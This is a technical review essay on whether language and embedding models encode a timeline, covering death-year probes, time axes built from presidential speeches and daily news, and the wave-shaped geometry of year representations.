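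In the most informative experiment, a new probe on the remainder still ordered people within centuries, with a correlation of 0.13 for Llama-2. After he also removed the static vectors' information beyond the century, the correlation fell to 0.03. Removing a random subspace with the same variance instead left it at 0.13, and the 95% interval for the difference between the two removals runs from −0.13 to −0.07. For Pythia, the correlation fell from 0.09 to 0.00. So most of the little order that the probe finds within centuries is also in the word vectors. Adding the static vectors to the full activations raised R-squared by at most 0.01, so Llama-2's activations contain nearly all the date information in the word vectors.

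These probes weren't well suited to finding order within centuries, though. Each one was trained to predict the full year of death, but only the 0.4% of the variance that lies within centuries was still predictable, so nearly everything it had to fit was noise. A better probe would be trained to predict how many years before or after the middle of their century each person died. If it did much better than 0.13 on held-out people, Llama-2 would contain finer dates than either paper has shown.

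### Two centuries at a time

The holdout test in the 2023 paper removed one century at a time. Barenholtz used a harsher version that divided the death years into five blocks of roughly equal size. He fitted the probe to four blocks and predicted the death years in the fifth, using a preselected layer of each language model. The table gives the median error in years for each held-out block.

| Period held out | GloVe | Pythia-2.8B | Llama-2-7B |
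|---|---|---|---|
| 935 BC to 1150 | 644 | 538 | 509 |
| 1151 to 1385 | 174 | 191 | 133 |
| 1386 to 1599 | 156 | 137 | 108 |
| 1600 to 1814 | 183 | 133 | 97 |
| 1815 to 2021 | 398 | 328 | 337 |
| Random people held out | 174 | 139 | 101 |

Over all five blocks together, R-squared was 0.19 for Llama-2, 0.11 for Pythia, −0.11 for GloVe, −0.16 for Word2Vec and −0.27 for the entity vectors. Llama-2's R-squared had been 0.78 under a random split.

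The two holdout tests are consistent, because nearly all the failures are in the blocks at the ends of the date range. Llama-2 dates the three middle blocks about as well as it dates people withheld at random. The block from 1386 to 1599 is weak evidence of interpolation, because it lies near the average of all the dates, and guessing that average would be about 100 years off. But for people who died between 1600 and 1814, the same guess would be off by roughly 350 years. Llama-2 was off by 97 years and GloVe by 183, so both do interpolate.

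Extrapolation fails at the recent end. Someone in the last block typically died around 1918. If nearly all the errors run in the same direction, as they should when the probe has seen nobody who died after 1814, an error of 337 years puts that person at about 1580. That is earlier than even the start of the last block the probe saw, so the predictions don't continue past the fitted period. A direction that tracked the calendar would keep predicting later dates for later deaths, whereas overlapping period features or a drifting vocabulary would behave much like this.

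Always guessing the average death year of the fitted blocks would give a pooled R-squared of around −0.5 rather than zero, because withholding a late block makes the average of the other four earlier, and vice versa. GloVe's −0.11 is a modest improvement on that baseline.

The gap between Llama-2 and the entity vectors is the best evidence in either paper that the language model has something more than fixed associations. The two scored the same when the training data included every period, but Llama-2 scored 0.46 higher when whole periods were missing, which suggests that its directions for different periods align better. The comparison isn't clean, because Llama-2 has 4,096 dimensions while the entity vectors have 300 and cover fewer people. Repeating the comparison on the same people, with Llama-2 reduced to 300 components, would remove both differences.

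Llama-2-7B is also the largest model Barenholtz tested, and he notes that larger models may generalise better. Llama-2-70B was only modestly more accurate on the figures, at 0.835, but improved much more on the artworks and headlines.

### Seventy years of songs, films and books

Barenholtz didn't reanalyse the artworks, which are the harder case for his argument. They span only 70 years, so sorting them into the right century adds nothing to the score, yet Llama-2-70B reached 0.885 on them.

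Bai, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Incongruence*, provide part of the missing test on a newer model, but without static vectors for comparison. They were studying how role-playing affects the way a model handles dates, and fitted probes to the same artworks as a check. On Llama-3.1-8B without role-play, Spearman's correlation was 0.87 and the root-mean-square error was 7.3 years. Within individual five-year periods, the correlation fell to between −0.11 and 0.31. They conclude that the model captures the broad order of events but not precise years.

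The correlation falls for the same reason that it is low within centuries, which statisticians call restriction of range. Over a shorter period, the dates vary less while the errors stay the same size. The number of artworks in each period suggests that the dates have a standard deviation of about 17 years overall and 1.4 years within a five-year period. With an error of 7.3 years, the formula above predicts a correlation of 0.17 within five-year periods. The actual average, weighted by the number of works in each period, is 0.21, so the probe orders works within five years slightly better than its overall error would suggest. The one negative correlation comes from 69 works, so few that chance could explain it.

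Longer periods would make a sharper test. If the release dates in Llama-2-70B lie on a smooth but noisy timeline, its R-squared of 0.885 implies a correlation of about 0.43 within decades. If the model only sorts works into decades, the correlation should be close to zero. More than 6,000 test items are enough to distinguish the two. Static entity vectors should get the same test on the same works. If they also ordered works within decades at about 0.4, the artworks would add nothing to the case for Llama-2, and the next question would again be whether the vectors had learned years printed beside the titles. If their correlation were much lower, the language model would have a finer timeline than fixed associations provide.

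Even that result would leave one confound, because every title came with its creator's name. A model that encodes when Queen were active can date any Queen song to within a decade or so without any information about the song itself. Putting all of a creator's works on the same side of the split doesn't prevent this, since the model already encodes the creator's dates. Comparing works by the same creator would remove the confound. "Bohemian Rhapsody" came out in 1975 and "Radio Ga Ga" in 1984, and a direction that reliably orders such pairs correctly must reflect more than the band's name.

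## Speeches and news articles ordered by commercial embedding models

In September 2026, Feuerstein and colleagues used American presidents' annual addresses to look for a timeline in commercial embedding models, whose internal states are hidden from users. They reported values of Kendall's tau as high as 0.87. A president's name dates a speech much as a band's name dates a song, and each president gives up to eight of these addresses. The researchers also found a timeline in five years of daily news, but it failed on articles from outside the period used to define it.

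### An axis from pairs of speeches

The method needs $K$ pairs of seeds. If $e_k$ is the vector of the earlier text in pair $k$ and $l_k$ the vector of the later one, the axis and the score of a text $x$ are

$$a = \sum_{k=1}^{K} (l_k - e_k), \qquad s(x) = \frac{x \cdot a}{\lVert x \rVert \, \lVert a \rVert}$$

The speeches run from 1988 to 2019. The team chose the $K$ pairs of speeches furthest apart in time, using no speech twice. They embedded each speech with Voyage AI's voyage-lite-01 and with OpenAI's ada-002.

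The two results may not cover whole speeches, because the team cut each speech to the longest text the model accepts. Voyage AI's documentation page *Text Embeddings* gives that limit as 4,000 tokens for voyage-lite-01, or roughly 3,000 words. The Council on Foreign Relations counted about 7,000 words in an average Obama address and 9,190 in Clinton's 1995 address. So voyage-lite-01 typically received less than half of a speech, and the comparison between models may also reflect differences in how much text each received.

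With a single pair of seeds, the scores fluctuated from year to year. Tau rose for both models as the number of pairs increased, and the team recommends using at least three. The table gives tau at three pairs, along with a benchmark for the tau that speaker identity alone could produce.

| Speeches | voyage-lite-01 | ada-002 | Presidents in order, speeches within each at random |
|---|---|---|---|
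| All | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| Republican | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Democratic | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.53 |

The party sets are too small to support Feuerstein and colleagues' interpretation that the differences between the first two columns reflect how well each model captures time. With 16 speeches in a set, the gap between 0.71 and 0.80 is a difference of only five or six pairs out of 120.

### Six presidents in order

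One speech a year from 1988 to 2019 means one by Ronald Reagan, four by George H. W. Bush, eight each by Bill Clinton, George W. Bush and Barack Obama, and three by Donald Trump. Ballotpedia's *Presidential addresses to joint sessions of Congress* confirms these counts. Suppose an axis puts the presidents in the right order but shuffles each president's own speeches. Of the 496 pairs of speeches, 93 are by the same president and cancel out on average. The other 403 are all correct, so

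$$\tau = \frac{403}{496} = 0.81$$

The same sum gives 83/120 for Republicans and 64/120 for Democrats.

*A ripple in time* (2023) identified the speaker of State of the Union addresses by 42 presidents with about 95% accuracy and estimated the dates of the addresses to within about one presidential term. A reader who recognised the president and guessed the middle of his time in office would do roughly as well.

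Simple word statistics can recover much of the date order of presidents' speeches without an embedding model, as they can for the death years of historical figures. *Temporal Sequencing of Documents* (2023) took ten of these speeches, spaced 23 years apart from 1810 onwards, and looked for the order in which word use changes most gradually. The result had a Spearman correlation of 0.95 with the true order. One of the useful words was "Britain", which gradually disappears from the later speeches.

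On the full set, both models fall short of the speaker benchmark, ada-002 by a long way. Party could explain ada-002's shortfall. With three pairs of seeds, nearly all the seeds are Republican speeches, from Reagan and the elder Bush at one end and Trump at the other. If Democratic speeches sit a little to one side along that axis, Clinton and Obama both shift the same way, and one of them may change places with George W. Bush. Swapping two neighbouring presidents with eight speeches each would lower the benchmark from 0.81 to 0.55, close to ada-002's 0.59. *Mixed Membership Word Embeddings for Computational Social Science* (2017) offers some support for this explanation. It found that the addresses lay almost in a line by year, but were also well separated by party at any given time. It also found that George W. Bush's speeches lay near a "war on terror" topic.

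The party sets exceed the benchmark, at least for the better model on each. But the order of presidents is hardly a finding, because all the early Democratic seeds are Clinton's and all the late ones are Obama's, so the seeds already place Clinton before Obama. Among Republicans, only George W. Bush is left to place, and anything that resembles neither end lands in the middle. The order within each president's speeches would be informative, but that depends on whether the team scored the seeds.

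### Scoring the seeds

A seed's position on the axis is biased because the seed helps to define the axis. Each speech's vector is its president's average plus an individual part $v_i$. Vectors from voyage-lite-01 have 1,024 dimensions, so the individual parts of different speeches could be nearly at right angles, with dot products close to zero. A late seed's dot product with $a$ contains the term $v_i \cdot v_i$, which is always positive, and an early seed's contains the same term with a minus sign. Other speeches have no such term. The seeds therefore move outwards, past other speeches by the same president, even if the embeddings contain no information about which speech came first.

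Scoring an axis on the seeds, the items used to build it, can make random data appear to be ordered by date. For 32 random vectors with random dates, an axis built from the most distant pairs has an expected tau of 0.12 with one pair, 0.33 with three and 0.69 with ten when the seeds are included in the score. A rise in tau with the number of pairs, $K$, is therefore weak evidence of a better axis unless the seeds are left out.

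The team left the seeds out of the scoring when they used the most distant ones on the daily news. The reported values give a clue to whether they did the same for the speeches. Without ties, reversing one pair changes tau by two divided by the number of pairs, so sixteen Democratic speeches can give 0.700 or 0.717 but nothing that rounds to 0.71. Leaving out six seeds doesn't explain the reported values either, since ten speeches can't give 0.80.

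According to *All of our State of the Union (SOTU) Resources* from the American Presidency Project, which supplied the texts, a new president's first address is technically not a State of the Union, and the archive doesn't file it as one. Without those five addresses, 13 Republican and 14 Democratic speeches remain, and all four party values become possible: 68/78 and 56/78 for Republicans, 65/91 and 73/91 for Democrats. If the seeds are also removed, 0.87 and 0.80 become impossible again. This suggests that the team scored 27 speeches, including the seeds. The evidence is indirect, and four arbitrary two-decimal values would all fit these two set sizes about 3% of the time.

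If so, the benchmark has to include the head start. On the 14 Democratic speeches, 49 pairs are between Clinton and Obama. Each president has three seeds and four other speeches, and pushing the seeds outwards puts another 12 pairs per president in the right order. The remaining pairs cancel out on average, which leaves

$$\tau = \frac{49 + 12 + 12}{91} = 0.80$$

This equals ada-002's value. For Republicans the benchmark is 0.78, and chance alone would move it by about 0.07 either way, so 0.87 is not unusual. For all 27 speeches the benchmark is 0.83, above both models' values. The speeches are therefore not clear evidence of chronological order within a presidency.

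One could easily check this by rebuilding the axis for each speech without the pair that contains it, then counting only pairs of speeches by the same president. *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments* (2024) describes a similar leave-one-out test for seeds, in which a good seed still falls nearer its own end of an axis built from the other seeds. It also notes that researchers have mostly chosen seeds ad hoc, although the choice strongly affects the result.

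### Three ways to choose seeds

The news data don't have the problem of a single speaker. Feuerstein and colleagues averaged the embeddings of each day's articles from May 2020 to October 2025, which gives about 2,000 daily vectors. Averaging removes much of what is peculiar to single articles and keeps what the day's articles share. The team compared three rules for choosing seeds.

*Extremes* pairs the earliest days with the latest, as it did for the speeches, to test whether the days in between fall in order along the line from one end of the period to the other. All the models ordered the days well.

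*Random Control* draws days at random and randomly assigns them to the early and late sides, to show how well an axis with no information about dates performs.

*Random Sorted* also draws days at random, but puts the earlier day of each pair on the early side. It tests whether the order depends on the days at the ends. With larger numbers of seeds, this rule did even better than *Extremes*.

One likely reason is that neighbouring days cover the same news. The fifty early seeds chosen by Extremes all come from the first weeks after 1 May 2020, so the axis picks up whatever dominated the early pandemic. Fifty random pairs cover many different stories, whose effects on the axis partly cancel. They also leave most of the scored days within a few weeks of a seed, so the test becomes mostly a matter of placing days in small gaps between seeds.

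Random Sorted gave much higher correlations than Random Control, and the team took this as confirmation that the "arrow of time" is an intrinsic property distributed across the dataset. The comparison needs care, because the average tau under Random Control is zero whatever the vectors contain. This is because swapping the two sides reverses the axis, turning a tau of 0.8 into −0.8, and both assignments are equally likely.

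Suppose that each day's vector is a steady drift plus noise,

$$h_t = c + g\,t + \varepsilon_t$$

where $c$ is a constant vector and $g$ the drift per day. The difference between two randomly drawn days is $g$ times the gap between them, plus noise. If the drift is much larger than the noise, almost every random axis points along $g$ or directly against it. Half of them order the days almost perfectly and the other half order them almost perfectly backwards. Their average is zero, just as it would be for vectors with no order at all.

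The absolute value of tau separates these cases. For 2,000 independent vectors, tau along a random axis has a standard deviation of 0.015, so absolute values rarely exceed 0.03. If random seeds on the news data regularly give absolute values of 0.6 or 0.7, then date order is close to being the main way the daily vectors differ, and sorting the seeds mostly just determines the sign. If the absolute values are small, sorting has found something that random axes miss. It is therefore natural to report the distribution of absolute tau over many draws, next to the same distribution for simulated random walks. An ordinary permutation test would be less suitable because it would destroy the similarity of neighbouring days.

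Sorting also has an advantage that grows with $K$. Under Random Control, drift and noise both add up with random signs, so the ratio of drift to noise does not depend on $K$. Under Random Sorted, every pair pushes the axis in the same direction along $g$, so the ratio grows with the square root of $K$. Any steady drift, including drift in what newspapers write about, would therefore widen the gap between the two rules as $K$ grows.

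*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) gives direct evidence that changes in content shift embeddings over time. It averaged document embeddings by year for large web collections used to train language models. The yearly averages shifted steadily, and within one collection the shift was about half as large as the 2013 distance between two collections, FineWeb and DCLM. The spacing between neighbouring documents barely changed, so the shift was mostly in location. Such a shift can occur even if the embedding model does not represent the year.

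### Days beyond the seeds

The timeline could order days that fell between the seeds, but not days outside that range. When the team projected later days onto an axis built from earlier ones, the scores did not continue in a straight line, and projecting earlier days onto an axis built from later ones also failed. Performance got worse the further the days were from the seeds.

A high-dimensional random walk, which has no representation of time, predicts much the same pattern. If the axis runs from one seed on day $p$ to another on day $q$, a day's score, measured from day $p$, depends on how many of the steps between the seeds have happened by then:

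$$s_t \propto \begin{cases} 0 & t \le p \\ t - p & p < t < q \\ q - p & t \ge q \end{cases}$$

The score rises in a straight line between the seeds and is flat outside them. A reader who saw only the range between the seeds would think the axis measured time.

The team found another pattern that separates the two explanations better. Seeds close to the days being ordered gave a more accurate axis than seeds from the whole period. If there were one straight date direction with noise around it, distant seeds should do at least as well, since a longer baseline averages to a more accurate direction. On a random walk, by contrast, the route between two nearby days hardly points along the route for the whole period. Over 100 days out of 2,000, an axis from the two ends of the short interval separates them $\sqrt{20}$, or about 4.5, times as widely as an axis from the ends of the whole period. (A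 timeline that bends could also favour local axes.)

Tau was also higher for longer intervals than for short ones. However, short intervals restrict the range of dates, which would lower tau whether the timeline comes from drift or from a representation of dates.

Feuerstein and colleagues describe the axis as a local ordering that reflects gradual changes in content, "rather than a universal, abstract 'time' axis". This seems right for the news data, and it agrees with the failure of Llama-2's death-year probe on people who died after its last training block. It also limits "intrinsic" in their other conclusion to mean that the order is intrinsic to five years of news and that the embeddings preserve it.

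### Masking names, years and events

One way to check whether content produces the ordering is to remove the content that gives the date away. *Text2Time* (2023), which trained models to estimate when *New York Times* articles were published, found that some articles contained their own publication date, and deleted those dates before testing. Feuerstein and colleagues went further and masked years, events and people's names. They report that the timeline still emerged, but call these results preliminary.

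Manchanda and Shivaswamy (2025), in *What is in a name?*, tested how names affect embeddings by making 20 versions of each of many film summaries, replacing the people and countries with randomly chosen ones. The average cosine similarity between versions was 0.76 for voyage-3-lite and 0.78 for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. They treat any value below 1 as bias, which is too strict, since a different country can change what a story is about. In their simplest example, most models placed a story in which Alejandro feeds an injured bird closer to one in which Alejandro eats it than to one in which a man called Jelani feeds it. In a speech, the names of presidents, opponents and foreign leaders could provide much of the information about its date.

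Feuerstein and colleagues dated book titles with and without the author's name, and their experiments similarly suggest that the added context improves accuracy. This is useful for dating books, but it again leaves open whether the vector reflects the book's date or the author's.

A timeline that still appears after names are masked is hard to interpret, because the surrounding text can also hint at the date. An article with "Covid-19" masked may still mention lockdowns, vaccines and intensive care. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which language models could often reconstruct masked names and dates from context.

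Masking can also weaken the timeline by damaging the text. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini predict credit rating cuts from transcripts of companies' earnings calls. Masking made the predictions worse even for calls that took place after the model's training data ended, whose outcomes it couldn't have memorized. Much of the loss came from passages that the model still cited but interpreted differently. They tested a model that generates answers, but masking could change a text's embedding in the same way. If so, a drop in tau after masking would partly reflect this damage.

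Exchanging details avoids some of this damage. Take an address from 1995 and one from 2015, and give the first the names, years and events of the second, fitted to the same roles. If $s_{95}$ and $s_{15}$ are the original scores and $s_{\text{mix}}$ is the score of the altered speech, the share of the gap that the exchanged details carry is

$$\frac{s_{\text{mix}} - s_{95}}{s_{15} - s_{95}}$$

A share near 1 means the score depends mostly on the names and events, and a share near 0 means it depends mostly on everything else, such as style and the choice of issues. The altered speech will read oddly in places, so it would be sensible to make the same swap between two speeches from neighbouring years and check that the score hardly changes.

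### Written in one year, about another

Even a perfect ordering would not show which date the axis tracks. *It's High Time* (2025), a survey of how systems answer questions about time, distinguishes a document's publication date from its focus time, the period it discusses. Its example is a 2021 article about the attacks of 11 September 2001. The article uses the vocabulary of 2021 to discuss events from twenty years earlier.

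Annual addresses and daily news are mostly about the present, so the two dates usually coincide. Feuerstein and colleagues acknowledge this and leave cases where the dates differ to future work.

Some texts have a publication date but aren't about any particular date, such as a finding that a drug lowers blood pressure. *Learning Scientific Trajectories to Predict Future Biomedical Discoveries* (2026) fitted a linear regression to embeddings of the conclusions of biomedical studies and recovered a rough signal of when they were published, with considerable overlap between periods. The signal must come from the methods, topics and terms current at the time, so embeddings can order texts by writing date even when the texts describe no datable event. The paper suggests that embeddings may organise conclusions along a temporal trajectory, but changing research fashions would produce the same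 pattern.

A system can be designed to keep a passage's date separate from the period the passage discusses. *TEMPS* (2026), a search model for questions about time, takes a passage and its date as separate inputs and represents the period discussed by a position and a spread. If a passage contains no expression of time, the model can't position it reliably and uses ordinary similarity of meaning instead. An embedding model that receives only the text has to mix both dates in one vector.

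For the news axis, the separating test needs articles whose two dates differ but both fall inside the fitted period, since the axis fails outside it. The 2021 article about 2001 wouldn't do. Articles from 2024 that look back on the lockdowns of 2020 would, with articles from 2024 on current events and articles from 2020 on the lockdowns for comparison. With several subjects and years, one can fit

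$$s = \alpha + \beta_w W + \beta_f F$$

where $W$ is the year of writing and $F$ the year discussed. If $\beta_f$ is near zero, the axis dates the prose. If $\beta_w$ is near zero, it dates the subject, though possibly only by recognising words such as "lockdown". Writers also choose which past events to revisit, and an anniversary piece often draws a lesson for the present, so even a retrospective article will contain some of the vocabulary of its own year.

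## Years that lie on a curve

An axis built from seeds gives each text a single score, which treats time as a straight line. But several groups have found that the vectors for years lie along a curve. A straight direction can then misorder the years even if the model represents them distinctly and in sequence, so a poor result along one direction may not mean that the model represents time poorly.

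### Circles in GPT-2

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) inspired the search for a timeline among GPT-2's features with *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They examined 1,000 clusters of SAE features at layer 7 and found three whose rebuilt activations fell in order around a circle: one for weekdays, one for months and one for twentieth-century years. The first principal component mostly measures how active the cluster is, so they plotted later components, choosing those that showed the circle most clearly. For years, these were the third and fourth.

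They also defined a test that doesn't depend on the eye. A two-dimensional feature is reducible if some rotation splits it into two statistically independent coordinates, or if it is a mixture of simpler features that are never active together. Real data rarely meet either condition exactly, so two indices measure how close a feature $f$ comes:

$$S = \min_{\text{rotations}} I(a;b), \qquad M_\epsilon = \max_{v,\,c}\; P\Big(|v \cdot f + c| < \epsilon \sqrt{E[(v \cdot f + c)^2]}\Big)$$

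Here $I(a;b)$ is the mutual information between the two coordinates, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. $M_\epsilon$ is the largest share of points that fit inside a thin straight band. A feature that can't be split has a high $S$ and a low $M_\epsilon$. The weekday cluster had an $S$ of 0.95 bits and an $M_\epsilon$ of 0.475. Ranked by $S(1 - M_\epsilon)$, the weekdays came 9th of the 1,000 clusters, the years 15th and the months 28th. Another way of combining the indices moved the years up to 12th and the months down to 105th.

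The test can distinguish a curve from two unrelated features, but it can't show that the curve represents time. Each coordinate largely determines the other along any bent path, so the arch of a random walk should also pass the test.

A circle in the vectors also doesn't show that the model uses it. GPT-2 has a weekday circle, yet it correctly answered only 8 of 49 questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B correctly answered 31 and 29. In those two models, moving the weekday to another point on the circle in an early layer changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector. Engels and colleagues ran the same experiment on months, but not on years.

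### Distance along the curve

In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) looked at the same GPT-2 years in three dimensions and saw one curve that bends through all of them. They linked each point to its ten nearest neighbours and measured its position along the curve by the shortest route through these links from the average vector for 1900. The order along the curve matched the calendar with a Kendall's tau of 0.97.

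Recent years were further apart along the curve than early ones, so the team tried the scale $\log(2019 - \text{year})$, where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release. Distances between years on this scale had a correlation of 0.99 with distances along the curve. On the log scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is nearly six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901, and the 29 years after 1970 take up as much of the curve as the 70 years before.

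They chose the log scale after the plain one had failed, but the log scale has no constant fitted to the data, and 0.99 is a close match. They acknowledge that a single false link between distant parts of the curve creates a shortcut and can badly distort the distances their method produces.

### Waves from word counts

Curves like this can arise from nothing more than how often words appear near each other, according to Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. Their proof concerns static word vectors. Let $P_{ij}$ be how often words $i$ and $j$ occur within a few words of each other, and $P_i$ how often word $i$ occurs. Training makes the dot product of two word vectors approximate

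$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_i P_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_i P_j)}$$

which is positive if the words occur together more often than chance would predict.

Now suppose that for years, $M_{ij}$ depends only on the gap between them, so that 1810 and 1820 go together as often as 1950 and 1960, after allowing for how common each year is. Write $C(\text{gap})$ for this dependence, which Karkada and colleagues call the kernel. The dot products determine the principal components: apart from the subtraction of the mean, the years' scores $\varphi$ on a component satisfy

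$$\sum_j C(|x_i - x_j|)\, \varphi(x_j) = \lambda\, \varphi(x_i)$$

If we replace each year's score with a weighted sum of all the scores, giving nearby years the most weight, the pattern keeps its shape and is only multiplied by $\lambda$.

Waves have this property. Take $\varphi(x) = \cos(kx)$ and add the two neighbours at distance $a$:

$$\cos(k(x+a)) + \cos(k(x-a)) = 2\cos(ka)\cos(kx)$$

The result is the same wave multiplied by a number that doesn't depend on $x$. Since this holds at every distance, it holds for the whole weighted sum, and the same is true of sine waves. For months, which wrap around, the only other requirement is that the wave fits into the year a whole number of times. Plotting the slowest sine and cosine against each other gives a circle.

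Years don't wrap around. The first and last have neighbours on one side only, so the argument fails near the ends, and we need to know the kernel's shape. In Wikipedia, Karkada and colleagues found that, apart from a constant, it falls off roughly exponentially:

$$C(\text{gap}) = e^{-\text{gap}/\sigma}$$

The reach $\sigma$ is the gap at which the kernel has fallen to 37%. If we rescale the years to run from $x = -1$ to $x = 1$ and treat them as continuous, the sum becomes an integral:

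$$\lambda\, \varphi(x) = \int_{-1}^{1} e^{-|x-y|/\sigma}\, \varphi(y)\, dy$$

Differentiating twice gives back the same integral divided by $\sigma^2$, plus a term $-2\varphi(x)/\sigma$ from the kernel's sharp peak at $y = x$. After rearranging, this is

$$\varphi'' = -k^2 \varphi, \qquad k^2 = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\Big(\frac{2\sigma}{\lambda} - 1\Big)$$

which is the equation of a vibrating string, and its solutions are sine and cosine waves. The ends decide which frequencies can occur. At the last year, all the others lie to the left, and differentiating once gives $\varphi'(1) = -\varphi(1)/\sigma$. For a sine wave, this means

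$$\tan k = -\sigma k$$

Subtracting the mean leaves the sine waves alone, because they already average zero. It shifts the cosine waves by a constant and changes their condition slightly. The first three components are then, apart from their sizes:

| Component | Scores | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $\sin(k_1 x)$ | $k_1 = \pi - \arctan(\sigma k_1)$ |
| 2 | $\cos(k_2 x) - \sin(k_2)/k_2$ | $k_2 = \pi + \arctan\big(k_2/(1 + \sigma(1+\sigma)k_2^2)\big)$ |
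| 3 | $\sin(k_3 x)$ | $k_3 = 2\pi - \arctan(\sigma k_3)$ |

A component's variance is proportional to $2\sigma/(1 + \sigma^2 k^2)$, which falls as the frequency $k$ rises, so the slowest waves are the first components. A plot of the first two components shows an open loop, and the faster waves add ripples in further dimensions.

Vectors trained on Wikipedia follow the predicted curves closely for the years 1700 to 2020, with kinks around the two World Wars, where heavy coverage breaks the symmetry between years. Vectors from inside Gemma 2 2B also form the loop, although the theory isn't proved for such models. Gemma splits years into single digits, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 also have similar vectors. The stretched recent years in GPT-2 fit the theory less well, because a kernel that depends only on the gap between years should space them evenly. This may be because web text distinguishes recent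 years more finely than old ones.

### The first component turns back

The condition on $k_1$ has a consequence for anyone who uses the first principal component as a date direction. Since $\arctan(\sigma k_1)$ lies between 0 and $\pi/2$, $k_1$ lies between $\pi/2$ and $\pi$. A sine wave stops rising when its argument reaches $\pi/2$, which happens at

$$x^* = \frac{\pi}{2k_1} < 1$$

The score on the first component therefore always starts to fall before the last year, and by symmetry it also falls at the start of the range. The years nearest each end are in reverse order among themselves, and some of them score the same as years much closer to the middle.

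The size of the error depends on the reach. If each reversed stretch has length $w = 1 - x^*$, then $\tau = 1 - 2w^2$ over all pairs of years. The table shows the values these formulas give for the years 1700 to 2020.

| Reach (years) | Score peaks in | 2020 scores the same as | Tau | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1948 | 1876 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| 40 | 1958 | 1896 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 160 | 1984 | 1948 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
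| 800 | 2009 | 1998 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

As the reach grows without limit, $k_1$ approaches $\pi/2$ and the component becomes the half wave of a random walk, which puts every year in order.

With a reach of 160 years, the errors at the ends of the plot are systematic, even though the plot would look like a good timeline with some noise there. More data wouldn't remove these errors, and they would affect the most recent years, which are often of most interest.

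The angle around the loop doesn't have this problem. With the same reach, the years go about 250 degrees around the centre in the first two components without turning back. This may be why the GPT-2 features were in order by angle.

### Adding waves

A linear probe can do better than the first component because it can add several waves together. The calculation is simplest in the closed case, which is also the one for which Karkada and colleagues prove their result. There, a straight line is the sum

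$$x = \frac{2}{\pi}\Big(\sin \pi x - \tfrac{1}{2}\sin 2\pi x + \tfrac{1}{3}\sin 3\pi x - \dots\Big)$$

The probe's weights supply the coefficients, and the cosines get no weight. After $R$ sine waves, the share of the variance that remains unexplained is

$$1 - \frac{6}{\pi^2}\sum_{n=1}^{R}\frac{1}{n^2} \approx \frac{6}{\pi^2 R}$$

The remaining squared error is 39% after one wave, 24% after two and 11% after five. Eventually, doubling the number of waves halves it. The error falls slowly because the line has to jump from 1 back to −1 where the circle closes.

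An open timeline has no such jump. With a reach of 160 years, the first sine wave alone gives an R-squared of 0.953, the first two give 0.991 and the first three give 0.997. A probe limited to a few components can therefore predict the year well, which may partly explain why Gurnee and Tegmark's rank correlations rose so early as they added components.

In the same example, the reading turns back at 1984 with one wave, 2000 with two and 2006 with three. In the continuous version of the theory, the turning point gets closer to the last year but never reaches it. Every sine wave satisfies $\varphi'(1) = -\varphi(1)/\sigma$, so any sum of them that is positive at the last year is falling there. Adding cosines doesn't help, because they can't correct both ends at once. With enough waves, the reversed stretch becomes shorter than a year and no longer matters.

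Karkada and colleagues tested the predicted rate on Wikipedia vectors for the years 1900 to 2020. They repeatedly fitted probes to 60 randomly chosen years, and the error on those years fell as predicted. At 60 components, the probe fitted its training years exactly and the error on the other years rose sharply. A ridge penalty removed this spike.

A curve can also explain why date directions fail outside the period used to fit them, as the news axis and the death-year probe did. A direction fitted to one stretch of a curve points along that stretch, so scores flatten or fall once the curve bends away. These failures therefore give no reason to prefer drift as an explanation over a genuine timeline that curves.

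### Deleting the co-occurrences

If the curve depends on how often years occur together, deleting those occurrences should destroy it. Karkada and colleagues tried this with months. They set $M_{ij}$ to zero for every pair of months, as if months appeared together only by chance, and recomputed 1,000-dimensional vectors for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order. (They left out "May" when finding the plane, because the word has another meaning.)

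The other words had preserved the order. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" the other way round. Karkada and colleagues model this with a hidden variable $t$, the time of year. Word $i$ has a typical time $t_i$, and its frequency rises around it:

$$P(i \mid t) = P(i)\,\big(1 + g(t - t_i)\big)$$

where $g$ peaks at zero and averages zero over the year. If words occur independently once $t$ is fixed, averaging over the year gives

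$$P(i,j) = P(i)P(j)\,\big(1 + K(t_i - t_j)\big)$$

where $K(\Delta)$ is the average of $g(u)\,g(u + \Delta)$. Co-occurrence then depends only on the gap, which the earlier derivation had to assume.

The model also explains why the circle survives when the months are deleted. If $N$ words are seasonal, the sizes of the main waves grow in proportion to $N$. The deletion changes only 144 entries of the table, so its effect becomes negligible when $N$ is large. This explanation requires vectors with far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has words, because otherwise the dot products could reproduce every entry separately, including the deleted ones.

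In a smaller version of the experiment, ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the circle, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, didn't restore it.

Nobody has reported the same deletion for historical years. The experiment would take little compute with static vectors. If the years stayed in order, the timeline would have to come from other words, such as the names of people and machines.

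### Time as the cause of the correlations

In the hidden-variable model, words correlate with one another because each belongs to a time, and vectors that capture these correlations recover the order of those times. A date direction that "only" follows vocabulary can therefore still reflect time, since the vectors get their information about time from vocabulary. Finding the same timeline in plain word vectors, as Barenholtz did for death years, doesn't show that the language model's timeline is spurious.

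I think this weakens one common objection but doesn't answer the harder ones. The mathematics works for any hidden variable that shifts word frequencies smoothly, so the curve could reflect the date of the events, the date of writing, or an aspect of style that changes steadily. The theory also doesn't show that a model uses the curve, since static vectors can have it without any computation that relies on it.

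The deletion result also adds to the doubts about masking names and years in speeches, because ten words were enough to restore the order of the months.

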